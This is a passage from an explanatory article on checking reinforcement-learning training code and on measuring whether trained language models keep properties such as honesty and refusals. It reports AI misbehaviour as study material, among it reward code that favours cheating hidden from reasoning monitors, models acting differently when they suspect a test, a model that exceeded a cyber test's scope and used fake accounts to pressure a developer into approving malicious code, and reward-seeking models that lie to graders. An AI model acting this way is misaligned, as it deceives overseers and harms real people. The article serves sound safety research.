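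The effect can also appear in programs trained to make predictions rather than earn rewards. In a second test, a program predicted two random quantities that both average zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for the first adds at least 0.25 to the program's expected squared error, but makes the second perfectly predictable at the next step. Ordinary training kept the predictions near zero, while population-based training often pushed the first one above 0.5.

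Another experiment simulated a news recommender with 10 types of users and 10 types of articles. Seeing an article makes the simulated users more interested in its topic, and users who like the top article come back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. At accuracies above 60 percent, it caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. Context swapping didn't help, probably because the copies of the audience diverged and needed different recommendations. Because the simulation includes these effects on users by design, the experiment shows that an outer loop can strengthen them, but not how strong they are on real platforms.

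Krueger and colleagues conclude that a performance measure specifies only the goal, and that the choice of learning algorithm helps specify which means are acceptable. The same could apply to chatbots. Training with human feedback often treats each response as a complete episode, so it does not directly reward the model for influencing what the user asks next. If a company then chose among trained models by how often users returned, that selection would act as an outer loop that does reward such influence. None of these experiments tested that case.

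Developers can also act as an outer optimization loop when they adjust training in response to safety evaluations. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, warns that frequent adjustments can overfit a model to an evaluation even if the model never trains on it. Anthropic says it therefore doesn't develop fixes by repeatedly testing them against its main audits and monitoring.

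### What the reward can see

Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, which is one reason to leave it out of the reward. Suppose an honest solution earns 0.8 and a cheat that can't be detected from the answer earns 1. A grader that reads the reasoning deducts 0.5 whenever the reasoning mentions the cheat. Cheating openly now earns 0.5, but cheating without mentioning it still earns 1, so training favors hidden cheating over honest work.

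Anthropic's stated practice is not to train against its models' reasoning, but it reported that a technical error had given the reward code access to the reasoning in about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved computer use, office work and a few science and mathematics tasks. The same error had gone unnoticed in the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, counts this as at least the second independent incident of its kind at the company. It suggests testing for such errors by changing only the reasoning and checking whether the reward changes. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly affected how Mythos Preview reasons. Opus 4.6, the model's immediate predecessor, isn't a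 clean comparison because it had the same error. Mythos Preview also learned from transcripts of earlier models, in a chain that goes back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood guesses that Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's largely because of features of their training other than these accidents. Webull reports that Anthropic later estimated the exposure at at least 2.7 percent of episodes for its newer models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that new controls are meant to bring it below 0.1 percent.

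## Testing whether the code follows the stated objective

The error that exposed Claude's reasoning to the reward code affected three models. Redwood Research estimates that a few person-hours of checking would have caught it when it first occurred. Training curves rarely reveal such errors, so developers have to look for them. In the Amazon study of training frameworks, Wen and colleagues first detected 29 of the 32 silent problems by comparing one part of the program with a trusted reference. They first detected 21 problems by checking whether whole runs were stable and followed the training recipe, but only one of those was silent.

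The expected result has to come from a source other than the code under test, such as a formula, a separate calculation or another program. Tests range from ones that run in seconds on a toy model to one that repeats the whole training run.

### Tiny problems with a known optimum

The two-response example from the first section also works as a test. The developer replaces the language model with a policy that has a single parameter, the log-odds of the better response, but keeps the program's code for the loss, the advantages and the penalty. With rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 1, training should converge to a probability of 0.731 for the better response. The errors described in earlier sections lead to other values.

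| Error | Final probability of the better response |
|---|---|
| Reversed reward | 0.269 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.707 |
| Averaging over correct rollouts only | about 0.782 |
| Dividing the rewards once by 0.5 | 0.881 |
| k1 in the loss, or no penalty | Approaches 1 |
| Dividing by the standard deviation of each large group | Approaches 1 |

Noise can hide the gap between 0.707 and 0.731, so it helps to repeat the test with a smaller β. At β = 0.5, the correct optimum is 0.881, while using k3 in the loss leads to 0.809. A policy that stops short of the target may only need more training. Starting one run below the optimum and another above it shows whether this is the case, because a correct program approaches the optimum from both sides.

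Testing a policy that makes only one choice can't expose errors that involve response length or later decisions. Detecting the missing discount factor requires a task with at least two steps and γ below 1. For agents, the warehouse robot from the previous section serves the same purpose, since the designer knows that it should keep going outside.

### Exact gradients by enumeration

A toy model with two ordinary tokens and an end token, limited to four tokens per response, can produce only 31 different responses. A short separate program can list them all and calculate the stated objective exactly. Raising and lowering each parameter slightly and measuring the change in the objective gives the correct gradient without using the training code. The developer then runs the training code on every possible group of responses and averages the updates, weighting each by the group's probability.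 Because this average covers every group, it has no sampling noise, and the two results should agree up to rounding.

Suppose the better of two responses has a probability of 0.2 and the program uses groups of two. The correct gradient of the expected reward with respect to the log-odds is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The gradient of log π is 0.8 for the better response and −0.2 for the worse one. If both responses in a group are the same, all advantages are zero, so only mixed groups matter, and these occur with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Under GRPO, a mixed group has advantages of +1 and −1, and its update is

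(1 × 0.8 + (−1) × (−0.2)) / 2 = 0.5

The average over all groups is therefore 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.16. The table compares this with two other estimators and repeats the calculation with a reward of 3 for the better response.

| Estimator | Average update, reward 1 | Average update, reward 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct gradient | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| RLOO | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Subtracting the group mean only | 0.08 | 0.24 |
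| GRPO | 0.16 | 0.16 |

With groups of two responses and rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO passes the test and the version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation fails, even though GRPO distorts the objective in general. The group mean includes each response's own reward, which halves the gradient in a group of two. GRPO then divides by a standard deviation of 0.5, which happens to cancel the halving. The two effects no longer cancel when the reward gap or the group size changes.

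The developer should calculate the ratio of the program's gradient to the stated objective's gradient for several policies and rewards. A constant ratio changes only the size of the steps, or the balance between the reward and the KL penalty if the penalty isn't scaled by the same ratio. If the ratio varies, as it does for GRPO in groups of 16, the program optimizes a different objective.

The choice of policy also matters for the other terms. When the policy equals the reference, the correct KL penalty and the faulty versions all have an average gradient of zero, so the test has to use a policy far from the reference. Clipping has no effect until the policy differs from the one that produced the rollouts. Even a thorough test misses errors that appear only at full scale, such as a mismatch between two engines.

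### Changes that should make no difference

A developer can run invariance tests on the real model by saving one batch, computing an update, making a change that shouldn't affect the update, and computing it again.

| Change | Correct result | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Add 5 to every reward in a group | Same update, if the code subtracts the group mean | Reward clipping, responses in the wrong group |
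| Multiply the rewards and β by 10 | Gradient 10 times as large | Division by the group's standard deviation |
| Reorder the responses along with their rewards | Same update | Rewards attached to the wrong responses |
| Use more micro-batches or GPUs | Same update | Mean of means, lost gradients |
| Add padding | Same update | Faulty masks, scores read at the wrong position |
| Recompute token probabilities before any update | Every importance ratio is 1 | Active dropout, a different temperature |

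The batch needs enough variety to reveal the error. If every response has the same length, for example, the mean of means is correct and the test passes. An unchanged result can also indicate a problem. Multiplying only the rewards by 10 should strengthen them relative to the penalty, but GRPO's advantages don't change.

The comparison should include the weights after the update as well as the gradients. In one run that Wen and colleagues examined, 92 percent of the sampled weights that should have changed kept their old values. The weights were stored in BF16, and at a learning rate of 0.000005 most updates were so small that rounding erased them. In another case, splitting a layer across eight GPUs multiplied some gradients by eight. Wen and colleagues also export the model after one step with a learning rate of zero, which should reproduce the original file bit for bit.

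Changing the number of GPUs changes the order of additions, so even a correct program gives slightly different results. Wen and colleagues measure two sources of noise, the difference between repeated runs and the difference between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. They flag any error greater than four times the larger of the two. In the runs they examined, errors were at most 3.44 times the noise in correct programs and at least 4.35 times the noise in programs with known faults, so the margin is narrow. *TTrace* instead sets its threshold from a mathematical bound on rounding errors.

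A test may also be too weak to detect a fault. To address this, Wen and colleagues insert a known fault into a copy of the input for some of their checks, which pass only if they detect it.

Invariance tests cannot detect an error that affects both versions equally. For example, a program with a reversed reward would pass every test in the table.

### Constant and random rewards

A control run gives every response the same reward, so GRPO's advantages are all zero and only the KL penalty acts on the policy. A policy that starts at the reference should stay there, and one that starts elsewhere should move back. If the penalty has the wrong sign, the policy moves away from the reference, and if the k1 estimator is in the loss, the policy drifts randomly without returning.

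The test becomes more sensitive if the developer also turns off the penalty and stops subtracting the average reward. If every response gets a reward of 1, the average update should still be zero. In the earlier example, where the code samples at temperature 0.5 but computes probabilities at temperature 1, the average update is 0.145. Dividing the loss by response length makes the average update favor shorter responses. Subtracting the average reward would hide both errors because every advantage would be zero.

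Rewards from a coin flip should also produce no systematic change when the program makes one update per batch. Any single run will drift at random, so the developer needs several runs with different seeds. With more updates per batch, a consistent drift may come from clipping. The same runs provide a baseline for judging real rewards, as in the MATH-500 experiments. Control runs can't find faults in the real reward because they don't use it.

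### The same run in two frameworks

Tests with toy models leave out the tokenizer, the data pipeline and the conversion of model files. Training the same model in a second framework covers all three. In *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, Tran and Dang (2026) fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 168,574 medical questions and answers in both PyTorch and numbat, a framework they wrote from scratch in another programming language. They fixed every relevant setting in a shared file.

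They compared the two programs' arithmetic, including the loss of the untrained model; the weights after loading; the exact tokens produced from the same record; and the loss on held-out data at 42 points during training. The untrained losses agreed to six decimal places. During training, the held-out losses differed by 0.134 percent on average, and the difference changed sign 12 times, which is consistent with random variation.

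The comparisons exposed 17 faults, five of which had already caused crashes or other visible failures. The fault with the largest effect was formatting the training text in a generic chat layout instead of the one the model had learned. It raised the held-out loss by 0.15, about 500 times as much as two arithmetic errors did. Comparing the tokens revealed this fault, but tests of individual operations and the comparison of untrained losses did not detect it. Tran and Dang recommend comparing the untrained losses first, which takes minutes, and then the tokens for a handful of records.

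They didn't measure how much two runs of the same program differ, so it is hard to say whether 0.134 percent is small. Limozin and colleagues, who found the DeepSpeed and OpenRLHF bugs by comparing frameworks, trained each version three times, so they could compare the remaining gap with the variation between runs. The size of the gradient also helped them separate the two bugs, because only the bug that lost gradients reduced it.

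Agreement between frameworks is weaker evidence of correct code than it seems, because separately written programs can contain related mistakes, as they did in a 1986 experiment that Tran and Dang cite. The PPO implementations that Liu and colleagues examined all divided the loss by response length, so comparing any two of them would not have revealed this error. Checking their gradients against an exact gradient from a toy model would have.

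### Monitors during training

Some errors develop only as the policy changes, and faulty hardware can corrupt a run that began correctly. The most useful monitors compare the probabilities from the engine that generated the rollouts, μ, with those from the training engine, π. Swift's *Training-Inference-Mismatch*, part of a training library's documentation, defines several of them in terms of the ratio w = π/μ for each sampled token:

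- KL divergence of π from μ: the average of −log w, or of w − 1 − log w
- chi-squared divergence: the average of w², minus 1
- effective sample size: the squared average of w, divided by the average of w²

The effective sample size, as a fraction of the batch, is 1 when all the weights are equal and approaches 0 when a few tokens dominate. Suppose 99 tokens have a weight w of 1 and one has a weight of 10. The average of −log w is only −0.023, but the effective sample size is 0.60, so the weighted batch carries about as much information as 60 equally weighted tokens.

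The average of w should be close to 1. Suppose the rollout engine uses top-p sampling, keeps tokens with a total probability of 0.9, and reports their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1, while the training engine uses the full vocabulary. Every ratio is then 0.9, and so is the average. If the rollout engine reports the original probabilities instead, every ratio is 1 and these monitors don't detect the truncation.

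A different comparison, between the average of −log π over the samples and the entropy of π, can find this error. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and the two values are equal when the tokens come from π. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the entropy is 0.611, but the average is only 0.488 if the sampler runs at temperature 0.5.

Swift can log its metrics during a run without changing the loss. Its chi-squared metric for whole responses can understate a mismatch because it uses the geometric mean of the token ratios instead of their product. For the 1,000-token response in the earlier example, which the rollout engine produces about 7.4 times too often, the geometric mean is 0.998.

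*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) lists what to check first for common symptoms. If the reward stays at zero, the developer should check whether rewards vary within groups and whether the code extracts answers correctly. If outputs change after a speedup, the developer should first check the KL divergence from rollouts in BF16. Such checks don't detect an error that is present from the start and leaves training stable, such as a reward with the wrong scale.

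### Changing an input that the reward should ignore

Redwood Research proposes testing whether the reward depends on a model's reasoning by taking random training episodes, changing only the reasoning, and scoring them again. The score should stay the same if the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning. Language-model graders may score identical inputs differently, so the developer also has to score some unchanged episodes twice and check whether changing the reasoning shifts scores by more than this noise.

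The edits have to include text that a grader would react to. If a grader penalizes only admissions of cheating, rewording a neutral sentence won't change the score, but adding an admission might. The test also misses reasoning that the model writes in its final answer, where the reward is supposed to apply. Redwood Research suspects that Claude models sometimes reason in their final answers and that the resulting pressure carries over to their separate reasoning.

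Reading the exact inputs to the reward code is a simpler check. Redwood Research thinks auditing 100 random samples would probably have caught the error that exposed 8 percent of episodes. If the samples are independent, the chance of including at least one exposed episode is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9 percent. An earlier error at Anthropic affected fewer than 0.01 percent of episodes, so 100 samples would have had at most a 1 percent chance of including an affected episode. A 95 percent chance of including one would take at least about 30,000 samples.

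Sampling a few episodes from every training environment is more efficient when the fault is in an environment's code. Redwood Research also suggests focusing some audits on influential parts of training, because the rarer exposure occurred near the end. It estimates that building a process to catch faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

Changing an input that should matter is just as informative. Replacing a correct answer with a wrong one should lower the reward, and the resulting update should make the wrong answer less likely. This test would have exposed the reversed reward in the GPT-2 project before training began.

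### Checks that a program learns from examples

Writing tests by hand for every framework takes time, and the code keeps changing. In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) present TrainCheck, a tool that infers rules from trusted training programs and checks other programs against them as they run. They also collected 88 silent errors with known causes, of which 32 percent came from user code, 32 percent from frameworks and 12 percent from hardware.

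The main example comes from BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face trained on 384 GPUs in 2022. Several GPUs held identical copies of some small layers. A bug in DeepSpeed limited the size of their gradients on only one GPU, so the copies gradually diverged. The loss looked normal, and the error went unnoticed for 10 days.

TrainCheck infers rules by recording the function calls and model states of a correct program, proposing relations such as "these two weights are always equal", and looking for the conditions under which each relation holds. Most weights in a model like BLOOM are different on each GPU, so the proposed equality failed 38 times for every time it held. A statistical filter would have discarded it, but TrainCheck found that it held whenever the program had marked a weight as not split between GPUs. With this condition, the rule exposed the bug one iteration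 after the bug took effect.

Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one iteration. Detectors that watched the loss, accuracy and gradient size found only two. TrainCheck missed one error that stopped training early because the program had miscounted its steps, and another that corrupted a saved copy of the model. Both involved ordinary variables that TrainCheck doesn't track. TrainCheck also found six previously unknown bugs.

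These rules check whether events happen in the right order and whether values match. To save space, TrainCheck records a short fingerprint of each tensor instead of its contents, so it can detect that two gradients differ but not that one has the wrong value. It also learns its rules from existing programs, so if all of them put k3 in the loss, a new program that does the same breaks no rule.

### Machine-checked proofs

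Testing covers only the cases that someone tries, whereas a proof can cover all of them. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, wrote a training system called Certigrad in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Their main theorem is

E[gradient computed by the program] = ∇E[cost]

The right-hand side includes how the parameters affect which samples the program draws. With k1 in the loss, the two sides would differ, so the proof would fail.

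They began with a program that always returned zero and used the unfinished proof to work out what the program had to compute. When they later wrote a faster version, the proof led them to two mistakes in it. They also found conditions missing from their statement of the theorem, such as that every average in it exists. The finished system trained a small image model as well as TensorFlow did and took 7 percent longer per pass through the data.

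George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, extend this approach to modern components such as attention and reinforcement learning objectives. Their main theorem about training is that backpropagation computes the correct derivative of any supported computation if the rule for each basic operation is correct. This guarantee is weaker than Certigrad's for objectives that depend on sampled responses, because it doesn't rule out errors such as using k1 in the loss.

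Both theorems use exact real numbers. Selsam and colleagues acknowledge that running Certigrad with floating-point numbers technically invalidates its specification, and they rely on an unverified library for matrix operations. George and colleagues also provide an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic, but one stage of training a small controller took about 1,212 seconds with it, compared with 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python. The proof does not cover their faster GPU code, and they list its correctness as an assumption.

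*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes TrainVerify, which proves that a plan for splitting a model across GPUs is mathematically equivalent to the original model. It takes the original as correct, so it doesn't catch errors in the objective. According to *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025), TrainVerify also needs a record of how each tensor relates to the original model, which many production frameworks don't keep. When a proof fails, developers may struggle to trace the failure to a line of code.

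None of these proofs shows that the reward is the right one. Certigrad's theorem holds for any cost that meets its conditions, including one with the wrong sign. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) notes that human experts must also check that the formal statement matches the designer's intention, because there is in general no automatic way to do this. A proof that the gradient is correct on average doesn't limit its noise or establish where training will end.

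### Failures and the tests that catch them

The table matches the main failures from earlier sections with tests that would have exposed them.

| Failure | Tests that would catch it | Where it would go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed reward | Tiny problem; swapping a right answer for a wrong one | Invariance tests; proofs about the gradient |
| k1 or k3 in the loss | Exact gradient far from the reference; tiny problem | The plotted KL divergence |
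| Division by each group's standard deviation | Exact gradients with several policies and group sizes; multiplying rewards and β together | Groups of two with rewards of 0 and 1 |
| Division by response length | Exact gradient with responses of different lengths | A second framework with the same division |
| Mean of micro-batch means | Splitting the batch differently; a second framework | Responses of equal length |
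| Gradients that never reach the optimizer | Splitting the batch differently and comparing the updated weights | Gradients read before the faulty copying step |
| Missing discount factor | Exact gradient in a two-step task | Any task with γ = 1 |
| Importance ratios far outside the clip range | Monitoring the largest ratio | The first update on each batch |
| Sampling at another temperature or with truncation | Constant reward without a baseline; comparing samples with the entropy | Ratios based on unadjusted probabilities |
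| Mismatch between rollout and training engines | Effective sample size and KL divergence between the engines | Toy models that run in one engine |
| Wrong chat format or damaged weights | Comparing tokens, weights and the starting loss with a reference | A falling loss |
| A learning rule that teaches an agent to avoid interruption | Tiny task with a known best choice | Average reward |
| Reward code that reads the reasoning | Changing only the reasoning; auditing reward inputs | Small audits, if exposure is rare |
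| Preferred responses becoming less likely under DPO | Monitoring their log-probability | Any check of the code against the DPO loss |

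## Testing whether the trained model kept the promised property

Developers have to measure a model's behavior to learn whether it has the property its designer wanted, because a program can pass every test in the previous section and still produce a model that lacks it. GRPO makes forecasts overconfident even when implemented exactly as published, and a correct KL penalty still lets a model stop refusing. A faulty program can also do no visible harm. Tang and Munos found that, with a very small β, using k3 in the loss gave about the same trade-off between reward and divergence as the correct gradient.

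### From a promise to a measurable claim

The promise "training preserves refusals" is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies what counts as a violation, which prompts it covers, which copy of the model is tested, the sampling settings, the highest acceptable violation rate, and the required confidence. For example, a developer might claim that, on dangerous chemistry requests like those users sent last month, the deployed model at temperature 1 gives usable instructions in less than 0.1 percent of responses, with 95 percent confidence. The developer has to set the threshold before seeing the results, because it is too easy to pick one the model meets afterward.

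The thresholds in this table are only illustrations.

| Promise | Measurable claim | Measure that could miss a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The model stays close to the tested reference | In every category of dangerous request, harmful replies rise by less than 0.1 percentage points | Average KL divergence |
| Forecasts are calibrated | Calibration error on new questions is below 0.05 | Accuracy |
| The agent accepts interruption | It avoids a shutdown in less than 1 percent of tasks that allow it to | Average reward |
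| Written reasoning reveals cheating | When the model cheats, its reasoning mentions the cheat at least 90 percent of the time | Share of reasoning that looks harmless |

Reward is a poor substitute for measuring the property directly because training raises reward whether or not the property survives. Rare failures also barely affect an average. If a harmful reply receives 10 points less reward and occurs once in 1,000 responses, it lowers the average by 0.01. When rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 10,000 responses has a standard error of 0.01, so the drop is hard to distinguish from sampling error. Accuracy can also stay constant while another property collapses, as calibration did under GRPO.

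To show that training preserved a property, a developer needs to measure it both before and after training. Suppose the refusal rate falls from 99 to 98 percent, which doubles the failure rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5 percent significance level, the developer needs about 2,300 separate prompts for each model.

### How many trials a rare failure requires

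If each response independently violates the rule with probability p, the chance of seeing no violations in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 trials produce no violations, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the violation rate is about 0.1 percent. This means that a model with a violation rate of 0.1 percent or more would pass such a test at most 5 percent of the time.

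| Rate to rule out | Trials needed with no violations | Trials needed with one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

A model that shows no violations in a test can still produce many in use. If it violates the property in 0.1 percent of relevant requests, a service that receives a million such requests a day would produce 1,000 violations a day.

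The calculation assumes independent trials. Sampling 20 responses to each of 150 prompts gives 3,000 responses, but if the model always behaves the same way on a given prompt, the 3,000 responses are only as informative as 150 trials, and the bound rises to 2 percent. In Larsen's refusal experiments, the 20 responses to a prompt usually received the same label, so repeated sampling is a weak substitute for new prompts.

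Choosing among models after testing also weakens the bound. Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints, each with a true violation rate of 0.1 percent and a 5 percent chance of passing, and releases one that passes. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one checkpoint passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent, so the released checkpoint needs a fresh test.

The grader has to recognize violations too. If it catches only half of them, 3,000 clean trials bound the violation rate at 0.2 percent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage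 flagged, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding all four again is a useful check, but a detector that misses half of all incidents would still catch four out of four about 6 percent of the time.

A small test is enough to reveal common failures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. The rate is 21 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 35 percent. This estimate applies to that evaluation, in which the model had internet access and ran without its usual cyber safeguards.

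### Shifted inputs and models that suspect a test

A bound applies only to the distribution of prompts that the test sampled from. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of prompt, which makes up 1 in 5,000 test prompts but 1 in 100 real ones. A test with 3,000 prompts has a 55 percent chance of including no prompts of that kind. The model would then pass, but its failure rate in use would be at least 1 percent, ten times the bound. Adding more prompts from the same source raises the chance of finding the problem only slowly, whereas testing each kind of prompt separately would find it immediately.

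Attackers deliberately shift the inputs. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.1 percent chance of success, has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A claim about attacks should therefore state how many attempts the attacker gets, and the test should include people or programs searching for prompts on which the model fails.

Test results are harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested, because it may behave differently when it doesn't. Suppose it recognizes 90 percent of the trials and always behaves well in those. Only the other 300 of the 3,000 trials then show how it behaves when it doesn't recognize a test, and the bound rises to 1 percent. If it recognizes every trial, the test gives no bound. Developers usually don't know what percentage it recognizes, since a model can recognize a test without mentioning it in its output.

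In one run of the AISI evaluation, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether this was due to better training or awareness of the evaluation. Only better training would give much reason to expect the same behavior outside a test.

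### Inferring a reward from behavior

If researchers could work out what objective a model had learned, they might be able to predict its behavior on untested prompts. In inverse reinforcement learning, they look for a reward that would explain the behavior they observe.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried this on two small language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained each model with PPO to avoid toxic language, using a known reward. They then collected non-toxic text from the trained models and toxic text from the originals, and looked for a new reward that scored the non-toxic text higher by a clear margin. This reward was a weighted sum of the original model's internal features, and the procedure penalized errors more heavily when toxic text received the higher score.

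The recovered rewards separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84 percent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 percent for the larger one. The researchers then used these rewards to train the original models again. The table shows the measured probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts.

| Model | Before PPO | Known reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
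| 410 million | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The results for the smaller model are encouraging. For the larger model, matching the known reward is weak evidence because that reward had hardly reduced toxicity. Both recovered rewards also matched the toxicity labels slightly better than the known reward did, so they had learned to detect toxicity but weren't copies of the reward that trained the models.

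The main obstacle is non-identifiability, meaning many different rewards explain the same behavior. Joselowitz and colleagues saved 60 versions of the smaller model's reward during fitting. Eight of these classified text about equally well, but some heavily penalized toxic text while others heavily rewarded non-toxic text. They consider this variety a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. It is a weakness for an auditor, whose choice would reflect their own preferences rather than how the model was trained.

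More data on the model's behavior can't fully separate the intended reward from the approximations that altered its effect. Even if an auditor knew every probability under the policy and the reference, and training had reached the optimum of the stated objective, the reward formula from DPO's derivation would leave an unknown constant for each prompt, and the auditor would need to know β to determine the reward's scale. Errors in the training program add more ambiguity. In the two-response example, a probability of 0.881 for the better response fits a reward gap of 2 with β = 1, or a gap of 1 with β = 0.5. It also fits a gap of 1 with β = 1 in a program that divides the rewards by 0.5. A probability of 0.707 could come from a correct program with a reward gap of 0.88, or from one with a gap of 1 and k3 in the loss.

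### Measuring the ambiguity

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimate a distribution of plausible rewards instead of a single one. They again treat the reward as a weighted sum of features, and start with a prior in which each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative. They update this distribution with pairs of responses, one from the trained model and one from the original, using the Bradley–Terry formula for the probability that the trained model's response has the higher reward. If the distribution is still wide after the update, many rewards fit these pairs.

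The method processes the data in five rounds, starting each round from the distribution the previous one produced. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained against toxicity, it ranked 75.2 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 76.0 percent for a single round. The distribution's width, measured as the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances, fell from −196 to −897. Accuracy therefore didn't measure how much ambiguity remained.

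The reduction is smaller than those numbers make it seem. If the features are this model's 2,048-number internal vectors, the sum covers 2,048 weights, and the variance of a typical weight fell by about 29 percent. A narrow distribution can also be wrong, because it shows only that few weighted sums of these features fit the data, and the true reward may not be such a sum. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that this form is restrictive for complex behavior.

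They therefore tested the recovered rewards by training the original model with them. The reward from the first round led to reward hacking, and the model wrote fragments such as "Edit. And" instead of sentences. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward and produced fluent text. An auditor who stopped after the first round would have had a reward that plausibly described past behavior but failed as a training objective.

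The variance of the reward distribution also helped to identify inputs on which the recovered reward was unreliable. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, they could use this variance to tell an affected output from a normal one 86 to 88 percent of the time. With an ordinary toxicity score, they could do so 55 to 58 percent of the time, which is close to guessing.

In both studies, the researchers knew the training had targeted toxicity and chose prompts that would show it. An auditor looking for an unknown objective wouldn't know which prompts to use, and might not have the original model for comparison.

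### Separating the grader's wishes from the developer's

A test can distinguish two objectives only if they lead to different actions. A model that tries to be honest and one that tries to please its grader both tell the truth when the grader rewards honesty, so more tests of this kind won't tell them apart. Researchers have to create a situation in which being honest conflicts with pleasing the grader.

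*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project by OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, measures whether models are reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model changes its behavior according to what it believes its grader rewards. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, and the model answered 4 when stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers.

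Statements in a prompt can make a model suspicious, so the researchers changed its beliefs through further training. They wrote artificial news articles, papers and textbook passages that presented a chosen claim as fact, then fine-tuned two copies of the model on opposite claims. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while the developer prefers ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

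grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second copy

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80 percent of its answers and the second in 30 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model with a fixed preference for comprehensions would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the developer's preferences would have a negative gap. Teaching only one belief would be less informative, because the model might infer that users want comprehensions too, or might have seen them mentioned more often.

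The researchers applied the method to several checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run focused on capabilities, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. When the documents set other authorities against each other, such as the user and the developer, the gap stayed near zero on average. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model more sensitive to graders in particular.

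The same pattern appeared for honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then faced a task that it couldn't complete without the tool. In another, it faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. At the late checkpoint, the model's honesty depended much more on which behavior it believed the grader rewarded than it had at the early checkpoint. A model that would lie if it believed the grading had changed could therefore still get a high honesty score.

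Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose dispositions they knew. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to exploit flaws in rewards, which raised its grader gap from 33 to 86 points. A second model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, consistent with Redwood's impression that it had learned to cheat only weakly. The researchers also trained three models, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measurements identified the right authority for each.

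The ordinary gpt-oss-120b already had a gap of 33 points, so a positive gap doesn't imply that someone trained a model to cheat. The method also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another goal. It requires fine-tuning copies of the model, so outsiders with only chat access can't use it. The o3 results come from checkpoints without safety training and may not apply to the released model.

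### Safety cases

No single test rules out every way a model could lack a property. A safety case combines evidence from many sources into an argument that a system is safe for a particular use. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence, and lists "defeaters", which are facts that would undermine that evidence.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline such an argument for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The danger is that it might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. During training, two AI systems argue over an answer, a judge picks the winner, and the winner earns the reward. The argument makes four claims:

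1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a limit, ε.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The theory behind debate predicts honesty only near a global equilibrium, where neither debater could get a higher reward by switching to any other policy. The first claim is therefore that the real training came close enough to such an equilibrium, which depends on several premises.

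| Premise | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
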